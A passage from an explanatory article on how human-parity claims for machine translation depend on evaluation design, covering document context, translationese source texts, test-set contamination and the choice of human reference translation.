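When the professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they had no significant preference, just like Microsoft's crowd workers, so expertise alone did not reveal a human lead. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation. Context also helps explain why the professional translators in the experiment by Toral and colleagues, who read the sentences in their original order, could tell the human and machine translations apart.

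The sentence results come from only two of the four raters in each condition. The researchers excluded the others because some of their sentences came from articles they had also read in full. When judging accuracy, the two remaining raters chose the machine translation for 49.5 percent of sentences and 36 percent of articles, so a change of raters doesn't explain the shift. Each of them also chose the human translation about 8 percentage points more often for articles than for sentences. But most of the drop in preference for the machine came from one rater, who chose it for 42 percent of sentences and 20 percent of articles.

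Whole articles also give raters more evidence, which could widen a gap even without errors that only context reveals. If one translation is slightly better in most sentences, a person who reads eight of them will notice more easily than a person who reads one. This could explain the change in fluency, where the human translation was already ahead on single sentences and its share of the choices, excluding ties, rose from 62 to 69 percent. But for accuracy, the machine was slightly ahead on single sentences, so more evidence of the same kind should have helped the machine. Instead, the human share rose from 46 to 58 percent.

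Another possible explanation is that the machine made a few serious mistakes. Each counts as only one loss when raters rank single sentences, but it can decide the verdict on a whole article. The experiment can't rule this out, but the researchers did look for errors of context in articles where the sentence judgments were mixed and the article judgments strongly favored the human. They found the inconsistent app names there, so such errors are at least part of the explanation.

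The fluency results surprised the researchers because fluency was supposed to be the main strength of neural machine translation. The researchers suggest that the accuracy raters may have been too generous to the machine, rather than the fluency raters too harsh. Most of the accuracy raters were native Chinese speakers, and machine translations tend to follow the source more literally than human ones. English that follows Chinese sentence structure may seem natural to a native Chinese speaker who can see the original. The fluency raters were native English speakers who never saw the Chinese. The researchers did not test this explanation, which would require giving both tasks to people with the same native language.

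Seeing whole articles led fluency raters to call more ties, but not to choose the human translation more often. This change is less certain than the one for accuracy because only one fluency rater's judgments were included in both the sentence and the article figures.

### The reversal in English-to-Czech translation

Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018) reported an even stronger result for machines in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*. Raters scored an English-to-Czech system significantly above the human reference. This would count as a claim of superhuman performance, but Bojar and colleagues warned readers not to treat the result as evidence even of parity. The raters had seen isolated sentences, while the human translators had worked on whole articles.

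In 2019 the same system took part again. This time, raters saw each segment in its place in the document, and they scored the human translation significantly higher than the system's. Additional rounds measured the gap under other conditions. Läubli and colleagues report the differences as percentages of one standard deviation.

| What raters scored in 2019 | Human lead over the 2018 system |
|---|---|
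| Isolated segments | 11–22% |
| Segments with document context | 24% |
| Whole documents | 39% |

Added context can't be the whole reason the machine lost its apparent lead over the human translation, because the human translation also led on isolated segments in 2019. The articles and the human translations were different that year, and WMT had stopped using source texts that were themselves translations. Any of these changes could have helped the human side.

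Showing raters the surrounding text also had little effect by itself. The range for isolated segments comes from two rounds, one with Microsoft's annotators (11 percent) and one with the people who also produced the official ratings (22 percent). When the official raters could see the surrounding text, the gap rose only from 22 to 24 percent. It rose more when they gave each document a single score. Standardized document scores are not strictly comparable with segment scores, but the gap also grew on the ordinary 100-point scale, from 4.3 points to 7.3.

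Popel and colleagues, who had built the system, had people score the 2018 texts again with the context visible, so the comparison was not affected by a change of articles and references. Even with the context, six professional translators still considered the machine more accurate in 49 percent of sentences and less accurate in 33 percent. For overall quality, they preferred the human translation by 56 percent to 32 percent because they found it much more fluent.

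As expected, annotators marked 11.7 percent of the machine's sentences as wrong given the surrounding text, compared with 5.2 percent of the human translator's. These errors had roughly cancelled out the machine's advantages elsewhere. Six non-professional raters had judged the two translations about equal overall, but when the researchers left out sentences with context errors, the raters favored the machine's translation by 49 percent to 29.

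These percentages also suggest why scoring whole documents can produce larger gaps. If context errors fell independently on each sentence, the chance that an article of eight sentences contained at least one would be:

machine: 1 − (1 − 0.117)⁸ ≈ 63%

human: 1 − (1 − 0.052)⁸ ≈ 35%

A difference of 6.5 percentage points per sentence becomes a difference of about 28 points per article. The true difference per article is probably smaller because real errors tend to cluster. For example, a system that confuses a name may do so repeatedly. But someone who scores the whole article is still much more likely to encounter one of these errors than someone who scores a random sentence.

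Raters who see context do not always score the human translation higher. In the 2019 English-to-German test, raters who could see the surrounding text gave Facebook's system a significantly higher standardized score than the human translation, although their average raw scores were the same.

### Three things called context

Researchers use "context" to mean at least three features of an evaluation. A rater may see the neighboring sentences while scoring one segment, give a single score to a whole document, or know what the translation is for and who will read it.

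Raters who see the neighboring sentences can catch an inconsistent name and still score every sentence. Castilho reports that translators often misjudged sentences shown in random order, and that scoring each sentence with the text in view avoided this. The scores are not independent, however. An experiment in *Calibration and Context in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* showed that deliberately worsening the translation of the surrounding text can change the score raters give a sentence. Sometimes the change is justified, because a sentence that clashes with its neighbors has a real fault. But a rater may also become irritated by a bad article and mark down its good sentences.

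Scoring a whole document rewards a translator for making it coherent, but yields much less data. A rater in the 2018 experiment read roughly 400 source or translated sentences per version to produce 50 article choices, and having so few choices makes it easier to miss a real difference. The score also doesn't show which sentence caused a problem. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) cites evidence that a layout aligning the texts sentence by sentence affects how efficiently some raters work.

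A rater who sees a whole document may still not know what its translation is for. Someone could read every word of a company report without learning whether the translation is meant for investors or for an internal archive. The evaluators of the Japanese company texts had a written description of the translation's purpose, whereas those in Läubli, Sennrich and Volk's experiment were asked only which version was more accurate or better English. Without such a description, a rater may reasonably prefer a literal translation that the intended readers would find useless.

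### How much text a rater needs

Castilho, Popović and Way (2020), in *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, asked speakers of 18 languages whether they could confidently translate 300 English sentences without seeing the surrounding text. The sentences came from reviews, subtitles and *Alice in Wonderland*. For 107 of the 300 sentences, more than 40 percent of participants said no. The researchers reasoned that if a translator can't be sure how to translate a sentence, a rater can't be sure that a translation of it is correct.

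How much context a translator needs depends on the target language. "I put it in my car" is easy to translate into a language with one word for "it", but in many languages the translator must know whether "it" was a suitcase or something else, because the pronoun has to match the noun's grammatical gender. To translate "Are you sure?", a translator may need to know how many people the speaker is addressing, their gender and how formal the conversation is. The next line might make the number clear, and a later "Thank you, Ms. Jones" might make the gender and formality clear.

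The researchers then showed participants 95 of the difficult sentences with the two sentences before each one. For 22 of them, more than 40 percent of participants still could not translate with confidence. A closer analysis of Portuguese and Serbian found that some sentences needed up to ten earlier or later ones, and others needed information about the whole text or a picture. Occasionally the necessary information was not available at all. For example, translating "So I ordered a replacement" into Serbian requires a verb form that gives the customer's gender, which is not clear from the English review, so the translator can only choose one and use it consistently.

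Castilho and colleagues recommend showing raters the whole text if it has 15 sentences or fewer, and otherwise at least ten sentences before and ten after the one being judged. They prefer showing about five on each side and letting raters open more as needed.

Castilho later measured the distances more precisely in 60 English documents, in which annotators had marked 1,353 problems that a translator into Brazilian Portuguese could not solve from the sentence alone. Gender accounted for 37 percent of the problems and ambiguous words for 31 percent. The solution was in earlier sentences in 67 percent of cases and in later ones in 22 percent, so a rater who sees only the preceding text will miss many solutions. About 6 percent of the problems required the whole text, and 1 percent required knowledge from outside it.

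The median distance between a problem and the information it depended on was two sentences, but a few much longer distances raised the mean to 9.7. The results differed greatly between kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Mean distance in sentences | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 2.1 | 1 |
| Reviews | 3.7 | 2 |
| News | 5.2 | 2 |
| Subtitles | 14.7 | 3 |
| Literature | 30.5 | 7 |

A play inflated the figure for literature, since its script repeats the characters' names with every line. Without it, the mean was 9.0 and the median 3. The legislation category consisted of a single document, so it is weak evidence about contracts or statutes in general. Even so, an evaluation that shows two preceding sentences may be adequate for much of a news article but inadequate for a novel. These distances apply to only one language pair, and a language that marks gender less often than Portuguese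 would need less context.

### Systems that translate whole documents

Microsoft's 2018 system translated each sentence without access to the others, which largely explains why it gave one app three different names. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk expected document-level systems to narrow the gap with human translation. Large language models can now translate a whole document at once, so the name they used in the first paragraph is available when they reach the last.

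A system with access to more text does not necessarily use it well. *English-Czech Systems in WMT19* (2019) describes versions of the Charles University team's system that translated several sentences at a time. Raters who saw the document context gave the best of these versions almost the same standardized score as the 2018 system, 0.402 against 0.401. In another 2019 test of English-to-Czech systems, Vojtěchová and others found that the best ones came close to human quality on audit reports. But their translations of a formal agreement were practically useless because none of them kept its defined terms consistent.

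Those systems are long out of date. At WMT in 2025, raters judged whole paragraphs, and the human reference still ranked below the top group in most language pairs. Giving raters more than a sentence is evidently no longer enough to restore a general human lead. The result does not show how much the effect of context has shrunk, since measuring that would require people to rate the same translations with and without context.

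If the effect survives in current models, it is most likely to appear in long texts. At the average sentence length in Castilho's documents, a 100-word WMT segment holds about six sentences. That typically covers the context needed to translate a sentence in a news article, but not a clue from three chapters earlier in a novel. The professional translators who strongly preferred published literary translations in 2024 may have been responding partly to failures to track such distant context, although style could explain their preference just as well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need raters who had read the earlier chapters, and a single judgment might then take hours instead of seconds.

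## Source texts that were themselves translations

Skilled raters who read whole articles can still reach a misleading verdict if the source text is unusually easy for a machine to translate. About half the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English news articles, so the system was translating them back into English.

### How WMT built the 2017 test

According to WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), the organizers took equal samples of online newspaper articles from August 2016 in English and the language paired with it. Professional translators then translated each sample into the other language of the pair. For Chinese and English, this produced 2,001 sentence pairs, about 1,000 originating in each language. The organizers used all the pairs in both directions, giving systems the whole English side to translate into Chinese and the whole Chinese side to translate into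 English.

Zhang and Toral (2019) point out in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* that this method halved the cost of making the tests. But it also made half of the source text reverse-created, meaning it had been translated from the language the machine had to produce. Microsoft's team and the people who wrote its new human translation both used the whole Chinese side.

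| Where the article appeared | Chinese source text | English in WMT's reference | English in Microsoft's new human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese newspaper | Original article | Translation | Translation |
| English-language newspaper | Translation | Original article | Translation back into English |

### Why translated text is easier

Translated text tends to differ from text first written in the same language, and researchers call the differences translationese. Zhang and Toral describe translations as simpler, more standardized and more explicit than original texts, with some traces of the language they were translated from. Each of these features can make a source text easier for a machine to translate.

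An English reporter may write "home", "residence" and "dwelling" for variety, and a translator may use one common Chinese word for all three. A machine translating back into English then has only that one word to translate. Explicitness in the Chinese text also helps with problems like the missing pronouns in the article about Zhang Binbin. A Chinese journalist can leave out "her", but someone translating from English may keep the pronoun, so the machine doesn't have to infer it. *Translationese-index* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists frequent pronouns and function words among the known features of translated Chinese. If the translator also kept some of the English sentence structure, even a fairly literal translation back will sound natural.

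Toral and colleagues checked whether the reverse-created half of Microsoft's test really was simpler by measuring the variety of its vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of different words ÷ total number of words

Longer texts repeat more words, so the team first cut the original Chinese half from 26,468 words to about the length of the translated half. The ratio of different words to total words was 0.193 for original Chinese and 0.171 for translated Chinese, a difference of 13 percent. In a text of 22,271 words, that would be about 4,290 and 3,810 different words.

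Translation may not account for all of this difference. In the random sample of 49 articles that the team had people rate, those originally in English averaged 25.5 sentences and those originally in Chinese averaged 7.3. A thousand sentences from long articles cover fewer stories than a thousand from short ones, so they would repeat names and topic words more often even without translation.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing different translations of the same text. They trained one small language model on deliberately literal Chinese translations and another on idiomatic ones, then calculated:

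translationese index = log P(translation | source, literal model) − log P(translation | source, idiomatic model)

P is the probability a model assigns to the translation. A higher index means the wording is more typical of literal translation, while the effects of topic and genre should largely cancel out because they apply to both models. The index correlated at 0.418 with expert annotators' ratings, so it captures some but far from all of what people notice. It also requires the source text, which researchers won't have if they are trying to find out whether a web article is a translation at all.

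### Splitting the ratings by original language

Toral and colleagues' raters ranked the human translation first in a comparison that used only text originally written in Chinese. The same raters also ranked translations of 204 sentences, from eight articles, that had themselves been translated into Chinese.

| Translation | Original Chinese | Reverse-created Chinese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.939 | 0.772 | 1.587 |
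| Microsoft research system | 1.199 | 1.059 | 1.231 |
| Google Translate | −3.144 | −1.832 | −2.819 |

When the source text was originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 0.74 higher than Microsoft's system, a significant difference. When the Chinese source was itself a translation, Microsoft's system scored 0.29 higher, which was not significant. With both kinds of text combined, the human translation led by 0.36.

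These scores are relative, so they can't show whether the machine did better on reverse-created text or the human did worse, but Microsoft's 0-to-100 ratings can. Toral and colleagues analyzed those ratings with a statistical model that accounted for sentence length and for differences between raters and between sentences. Ratings were more than 6 points higher on reverse-created text than on original Chinese for Microsoft's system, more than 10 points higher for Google Translate, and only slightly higher for the human translation.

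In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) split the ratings behind Microsoft's main result by the original language of each sentence. The table shows the average standardized scores of the human translation and Combo-6.

| | Original Chinese (92 sentences) | Reverse-created Chinese (89 sentences) | Both (181 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.218 |
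| Combo-6 | 0.042 | 0.434 | 0.235 |
| Human lead | 0.143 | −0.182 | −0.017 |

The combined scores, which are within 0.002 of the ones Microsoft published, are weighted averages:

human: (92 × 0.185 + 89 × 0.252) ÷ 181 ≈ 0.218

machine: (92 × 0.042 + 89 × 0.434) ÷ 181 ≈ 0.235

The human translation was ahead on the half originally written in the source language and behind on the reverse-created half, and the two differences almost cancelled out. The tie therefore depended on the share of reverse-created sentences. If that share is r, the human lead in these data is 0.143 − 0.325r, which reaches zero when r is 0.44. The human translation would have led by about 0.06 if a quarter of the text had been reverse-created, and the machine would have led by about 0.10 if three-quarters had been.

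Such ratings may reveal little about the quality of the writing. In the reverse-created half, the original WMT reference was the English article itself, as the journalist wrote it, yet raters gave it an average of 63.0 points, against 73.8 for Combo-6. They were judging how well the English matched the Chinese, so anything the translator into Chinese had changed or left out presumably counted against the original article but not against Combo-6, which worked only from the Chinese.

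The human lead on original Chinese is less certain than the table suggests, because a test on 92 sentences has little statistical power. Graham and colleagues therefore had crowd workers rate about 900 original Chinese sentences, shown in order within their articles. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 averaged 76.5, a significant difference. So even crowd workers preferred the human translation when they rated enough original Chinese sentences in context.

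### The same effect in other languages

The two halves of Microsoft's test contained different articles, and the English ones may have been easier. To see whether the pattern was general, Graham and colleagues compared the ratings of machine translations in 16 translation directions at WMT in 2017 and 2018. Of 302 system entries, all but about six scored higher on reverse-created text. The average difference ranged from 1.65 points for Russian-to-English to 18.04 for English-to-Latvian, and was 3.56 for Chinese-to-English. The reverse-created articles are very unlikely to have been easier by chance in every direction.

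Some of the difference may come from the references, though. WMT's raters in those years usually compared a translation with the reference, not the source. The reference for reverse-created text was an original article, but the reference for other text was itself a translation, and its errors could have lowered the scores. This can't explain the split in Microsoft's ratings, because those raters saw the Chinese source.

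Zhang and Toral found the same pattern across 17 translation directions in the tests from 2016 to 2018, but the effect was smaller where machine translation was better. The best English-to-Turkish system of 2017 scored 53.4 overall, but 40.0 on original text and 65.2 on reverse-created text. The best Russian-to-English system of 2018 scored 81.0 overall, and the origin of the text made almost no difference. If this trend holds, reverse-created text should inflate scores less for current systems than for those of 2018. But when a machine and a human translator are nearly equal, even a small advantage can determine which one scores higher.

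Reverse-created text affected comparisons between machines much less. In 24 of the 28 human-rated contests that Graham and colleagues examined, systems' scores on original and reverse-created text had a correlation above 0.93. The lowest correlation was 0.70, for Turkish to English in 2018. Zhang and Toral found some changes in rank, but mostly among systems whose scores did not differ significantly. In the 2017 Chinese-to-English contest, for example, the system xmunmt came first on original text and fourth on reverse-created text, but its lead on original text was not significant.

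Machines can keep the same ranking when the source text was itself translated from the target language, because such text raises all their scores. If two systems each gain 5 points, the difference between them stays the same. But if a machine gains 5 points and a human translator gains 1, the machine improves by 4 points relative to the human. The test can therefore be adequate for choosing the best machine and still be unfair to the human translator.

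WMT changed its method in 2019. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reports that all the test sets except French–German and German–Czech used only source text originally written in the source language. WMT had to prepare a separate set of articles for each direction, so it gave up the savings of the old method. The 2025 test followed the same rule in every language pair.

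Graham and colleagues argue that people rarely need to translate text back into the language it came from, so a test in which half the text is reverse-created will overstate how well a machine does for most users. There are exceptions, since a historian might want an English version of a Chinese newspaper's report of an American speech.

### Easy texts

Original source text can also be too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that in the WMT 2024 human ratings, the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 points. The best English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors.

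A test made up mostly of easy text can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose a human translator makes a serious error in 1 percent of easy segments and 10 percent of hard ones, while a machine does so in 2 percent and 30 percent. If 90 percent of the segments are easy, the overall error rates are 1.9 percent for the human and 4.8 percent for the machine, a gap of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 20 on hard segments alone.

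WMT's organizers responded in 2025 by choosing harder texts. Kocmi and colleagues used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, kept the documents with the worst predictions, and removed garbled ones by hand. For English news, they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports. The human reference still fell short of the top group in most language pairs, so easy text alone doesn't explain why machines now do so well. If the prediction model had learned mainly from machine translations, this selection would even have put the machines at a disadvantage, because it would have picked texts that are hard for machines to translate rather than texts that are hard for people.

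The organizers did not have enough literary text to select for difficulty, and literature was the easiest category. The English text was the first two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction website. A machine that translates it well may translate the published novels in the study by Zhang, Zhao and Eger poorly.

*North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, compares human ratings of one strong system on the 2024 and 2026 WMT tests. For widely used languages, the 2024 test was nearly solved, while the 2026 test was much harder. The raters and competing systems differed somewhat between the two evaluations, so the size of the difference in difficulty is uncertain. But a system that ties with a human translator on the 2024 test may have done so partly because the test was easy.

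### Faulty transcripts and machine-translated text

Some source problems give the human translator an advantage. In the speech part of the 2025 test, systems received videos with automatic transcripts that contained recognition errors. For translations from Czech, people corrected the transcripts by watching the videos, and the human translators worked from the corrected text. Systems could also use the audio, but a system that relied on the transcript had a worse source than the human translator. Speech was the hardest category for the machines, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect transcription errors as the cause. WMT (2026) again planned to supply faulty transcripts and have raters judge the translations against the original video.

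Machine-translated text on the web could have the opposite effect. A Czech news site may publish a machine translation of an English story, and a researcher collecting Czech articles could mistake it for original Czech. In *ComplexityMT*, Imperial, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested five systems on six languages, using language teachers' difficulty scale for reading texts. Harder texts were harder to translate, and machine translation made documents simpler in most of the languages. These results suggest that machine-translated articles would make easy source texts. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare the ratings that machines and human translators receive on original articles and on machine-translated ones.

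Even checking that no one translated an article may not be enough. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models often write Chinese that resembles translationese even when they aren't translating. Selecting difficult documents, as WMT did in 2025, probably removes some of this text, since simple wording is usually easier to translate.

### Test texts that a model has already seen

A model may also have seen the test during training. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, searched public training data for examples from two translation tests and found about 10 percent of them. They removed those examples from the data, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the rest, and then continued training with WMT 2023 test examples mixed in.

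Training on source texts together with their reference translations raised the larger model's BLEU score by up to 30 points and the smaller model's by about 9. The gain was up to 26 points larger on the 2023 test than on the 2024 test, which was not in the training data, so a general improvement in translation does not fully explain it. Training on only the source texts or only the references had small, inconsistent effects.

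BLEU rewards a model for reproducing the reference's wording, so these figures don't show how much human ratings would rise. Raters would score a memorized translation only as highly as the human translation it copied, but that is enough to produce a false tie, because the supposed machine translation would be the human translator's work.

Memorized translations can also help with a source language that the model was not trained to translate from. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that models that had seen a test's target texts in training could do moderately well on them in new translation directions. Replacing names in the source text consistently lowered BLEU scores, which gives researchers a way to detect memorization. A model that has memorized a passage may keep producing the old name instead of the new one.

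Another reason to avoid reverse-created text is that the correct English answer may be an article in the model's training data. Kocyigit and colleagues' results suggest that training on the article alone would usually help little, but the risk is greater if the training data paired it with a translation. WMT limits the problem by collecting recent texts, such as news from February 2025 for that year's test, and ordering new human translations. Tests of current models on the 2017 articles lack this protection, although using an unpublished human translation would at least ensure that the model had not memorized the translation its output is compared with.

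## Which human translation the machine is compared with

Even with skilled raters, whole articles and original source text, the result depends on which human translation the machine is compared with, because professionals' work varies widely in quality. Suppose five professionals translate the same article and raters score the results 65, 72, 78, 84 and 91. A machine that scores 78 beats two of them, ties with one and loses to two. Researchers could report the same machine output as superhuman or as well below human level, depending on whether they had hired only the weakest translator or only the strongest.

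Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, asks whether a machine should have to match an average professional translator or a champion. The chess computer Deep Blue had to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess players can be ranked by the games they win, but translators can't, so researchers have to rely on raters to identify the champion.

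Evaluators can reasonably compare a machine's translation with at least three kinds of human translation: the kind a client typically pays for, one by the best available translator, and one that experts had time to revise. A machine may match ordinary paid work long before it matches a carefully revised translation.

### Why human translations vary

Läubli and colleagues list several reasons why human translations vary in quality. Translators may misread a text in their second language, or write clumsily when translating into it. Someone who usually translates product manuals may struggle with news. Translators also have limited time and attention, and they do better work when they can check it or when their reputation depends on it. Many now edit machine output instead of starting from scratch, and some of the machine's wording can remain.

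Toral and colleagues found signs of such problems in the texts behind the 2018 parity claim. In the half of the test that was originally written in English, most of the Chinese sentences had grammatical errors or mistranslated names. Microsoft's human translation back into English included "Take a look of the astounding architecture" and a book about "Los Angles". Toral and colleagues suspected that the translators were inexperienced or that the text was badly edited machine output. They had no proof, and the translators into English were working from faulty Chinese, but a careful professional is unlikely to have written "take a look of".

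In another case, the suspicion proved correct. WMT told the agencies preparing its 2020 references not to use machine translation. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021), in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, noticed that the official English-to-Czech reference was oddly similar to the output of one online translator. Against this reference, the online translator had a BLEU score of 41.1 and the best system in the contest had only 35.9, although human raters thought the latter was far better. The reference was closer to the online translator's output in 104 of the 130 articles. When the researchers investigated, the agency admitted that its translator had edited machine output.

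The editor missed some errors and added others. For example, the Czech reference turned an invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a celebrity's mansion into one to a dinner at a place called Taco Tuesday near the mansion. But WMT's raters still gave the reference 85.6 points out of 100, significantly more than the 82.8 they gave the best machine. So a human translation made by editing machine output isn't necessarily weak, but the editing changes what the comparison measures. If a machine tied with an edited version of its own output, this would show that the editor had added little, not that the machine had matched a person working alone.

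### A translation edited for fluency

Läubli and colleagues ordered a second human translation of Microsoft's original Chinese articles to test how much the choice of human translation matters. A different vendor produced it, and a native English speaker did the final check, editing it heavily to make it read well. Professional translators then compared it with Microsoft's human translation and with the output of Microsoft's best system. The table shows their choices for whole articles, including the earlier comparison between Microsoft's human translation and its system.

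| Comparison | First text better | Tie | Second text better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: Microsoft's human translation vs. machine | 52.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Accuracy: edited human translation vs. machine | 50.0% | 9.0% | 41.0% |
| Accuracy: Microsoft's human translation vs. edited one | 64.0% | 9.0% | 27.0% |
| Fluency: Microsoft's human translation vs. machine | 49.5% | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Fluency: edited human translation vs. machine | 61.0% | 21.0% | 18.0% |
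| Fluency: Microsoft's human translation vs. edited one | 34.0% | 22.0% | 44.0% |

For accuracy, the raters significantly preferred Microsoft's human translation to the machine's but had no significant preference between the edited translation and the machine's. If the researchers had used only the edited translation, they would have reported parity if they had asked only about accuracy, but a large lead for the human translation if they had asked about fluency.

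The change in accuracy is smaller than the words "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Leaving out ties, Microsoft's human translation won 58 percent of its comparisons with the machine, and the edited one won 55 percent. In comparisons of single sentences, the edited translation won about 194 and the machine won 144. Läubli and colleagues report no significant difference here, but the sign test they used elsewhere would normally count such an uneven split as significant. The direct comparison of the two human translations is better evidence that they differed, because raters judged Microsoft's more accurate for 64 percent of articles and the edited one more accurate for 27 percent.

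The bilingual researcher who checked 150 sentences for errors of context also counted other kinds of errors. The table shows how many sentences had at least one error of each type.

| Type of error | Microsoft's human translation | Edited human translation | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words that changed the meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Incorrect words | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
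| All main error types added together | 129 | 177 | 237 |

The edited translation left out meaning in 41 percent of the sentences, compared with 23 percent for the machine. For example, the Chinese said that executives of the retailer Suning had recently been meeting with Apple, and the edited version dropped "recently". A rater judging accuracy should count this as an omission, though a reader without the source would not notice it and the sentence may read better without the word.

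The machine still made many more errors overall, especially wrong words and wrong word order, but omissions in the edited translation offset much of its advantage when raters judged accuracy. Läubli and colleagues infer that the editing caused the omissions, and recommend against heavily editing reference translations for fluency. Their inference is plausible, but the vendor's translator could have left out some of the information before the editor saw the text. To find out, the researchers would have needed ratings of the translation before and after editing.

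### The WMT claims of 2019

In WMT's 2019 results, Facebook's system appeared to outperform the human translation from English to German and equal it from English to Russian. Several systems also appeared to equal the human translation from German to English. Facebook AI's *Facebook leads WMT translation competition* announced that the organizers had "declared superhuman" Facebook's English-to-German translations, meaning that evaluators preferred them to those by human experts.

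WMT had already stopped using source texts that were themselves translated from the target language, and raters saw each article's sentences in order. But Toral identified three remaining problems. Raters saw only one sentence at a time, so they had to remember earlier sentences and couldn't see later ones. They were crowd workers and machine translation researchers, not translators. For German to English, they judged translations against a human reference instead of the source.

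Toral repeated the comparisons with the first 20 articles in each test, which contained just over 300 sentences per translation direction. Raters ranked the translations side by side and could see the neighboring source sentences and open the whole source article. Eight of the 14 raters were translators, and the others were native speakers of the target language with advanced knowledge of the source language. The table shows the translators' choices, excluding ties, with a separate figure for each of the two German-to-English translators.

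| Comparison | Human better | Machine better | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 36.9% | 34.9% | No |
| English to Russian | 42.3% | 34.4% | Yes |
| German to English, WMT's reference | 39% and 42% | 40% and 46% | No |
| German to English, other human translation | 46% and 57% | 34% and 35% | Yes |

For English to German, the results did not support the superhuman claim but were consistent with parity. Non-translators chose the machine translation 42.3 percent of the time and the human one 36.7 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. For English to Russian, the ratings from both groups contradicted the claim of parity. Non-translators preferred the human translation by 45.5 percent to 35.8 percent, so in this case raters without professional training also recognized the human advantage.

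From German to English, the result depended on which human translation the machine's output was compared with. The machine tied with WMT's reference but lost to the other human translation. The translators also preferred that translation to the reference, by 49 percent to 35 and by 56 percent to 37.

This helps explain how the original parity claim arose. WMT's raters judged translations by comparing them with the reference, so they couldn't rate the reference itself. WMT therefore entered the other human translation, and raters judged both it and the machine's output by their resemblance to the reference, even though the other human translation was better than the reference. The machine's output may have benefited because it was closer to the reference, with a BLEU score of 35.9, compared with 21.9 for the other human translation.

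The one non-translator who judged German to English disagreed with both translators. This rater preferred the machine to the better human translation by 66 percent to 19 percent, and also preferred the reference to that human translation. One person's choices can't show how non-translators generally judge, but which human translation is considered better may also depend on the rater.

The English-to-German tie is also uncertain because it rests on two translators, one who slightly preferred the human version and one who slightly preferred the machine's. Toral suggests that parity may have held there because the human translation was not as good as it could have been. Testing this would require a better German translation of the same articles.

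### What clients usually get

For a company deciding whether to use a machine, the natural comparison is the translation it would otherwise publish. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, which found that two bilingual evaluators ranked official company translations last, used this yardstick. The researchers collected statements of corporate philosophy from the investor reports of 33 large Japanese companies, one from each industry on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They compared each official English version with four machine versions:

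- Google Translate's output
- ChatGPT's translation from a minimal prompt
- ChatGPT's translation from a prompt with a specification, which described the purpose, readers and tone
- Google Translate's output as edited by ChatGPT with the same specification

Both evaluators marked the fewest errors in the edited Google version. The researchers weighted style errors, the main weakness of the official versions, at 1.5 and accuracy errors at 0.7. These weights may suit a text meant to impress investors, but they would be a strange choice for a contract. They also made it easier for fluent machine output to score best.

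Eighteen native English speakers, nearly all with degrees in fields such as accounting or finance, then ranked the versions by overall appeal without seeing the Japanese. They preferred all three ChatGPT versions, even the one from a minimal prompt, to the official translation, so the specification can't explain all of ChatGPT's lead. But the specification evidently helped, because readers ranked both versions that used it above the one that didn't. The official translations came last more often than any other version but also came first more often than Google Translate's, which suggests that their quality or style varied considerably between companies.

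Readers might object, for example, to an airline's official translation in which excitement "moves people to push what's possible" and the next sentence has no subject. The translation also explains the Japanese word for excitement, which some foreign readers might find helpful and others distracting. The researchers attribute the poor results partly to a shortage in Japan of translators with excellent English.

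The experiment covered one kind of text in one language pair. Only two of the 24 people recruited to mark errors finished the task, and one of them was also among the 18 readers. The readers had no source text, so they could not penalize mistranslations, although the researchers checked for serious accuracy errors and found none. People alone may not have written every official version. Of the 20 companies that answered a question about this, 15 had used only human translators, two had combined them with machines, and the others declined to say or gave no details.

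These results support the claim that ChatGPT can produce more appealing investor texts than those large Japanese companies publish. But the official translations were not chosen for their quality, so beating them doesn't show that ChatGPT can match a leading translator of corporate English.

Typical paid work is also a standard that changes over time. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators*, found that professional translators relied so heavily on machine help that the researchers had to forbid it for their experiment. The ban made the comparison between people and a machine cleaner, but clients today may rarely receive translations made without such help. A machine that ties with unaided professionals could still do worse than professionals working as they normally do, or better if machine help makes them careless.

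### Junior and senior translators

Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with translators at three levels. A junior translator might be a graduate student with a year or two of experience, and a mid-level one might have three to five years. Senior translators had at least ten years of experience, a professional certificate and near-perfect scores in the company's quarterly tests. They all translated news, technology and biomedical texts between several pairs of languages, and expert annotators marked the errors. The scores below account for how much of the text each error covered, and lower scores are better.

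| Translator | Minor errors | Major errors | Accuracy penalty | Fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 12.04 | 1.83 | 7.93 | 5.93 |
| Mid-level | 20.19 | 3.30 | 12.58 | 10.66 |
| Junior | 18.19 | 3.27 | 8.55 | 12.74 |
| GPT-4 | 20.43 | 3.71 | 11.12 | 12.95 |

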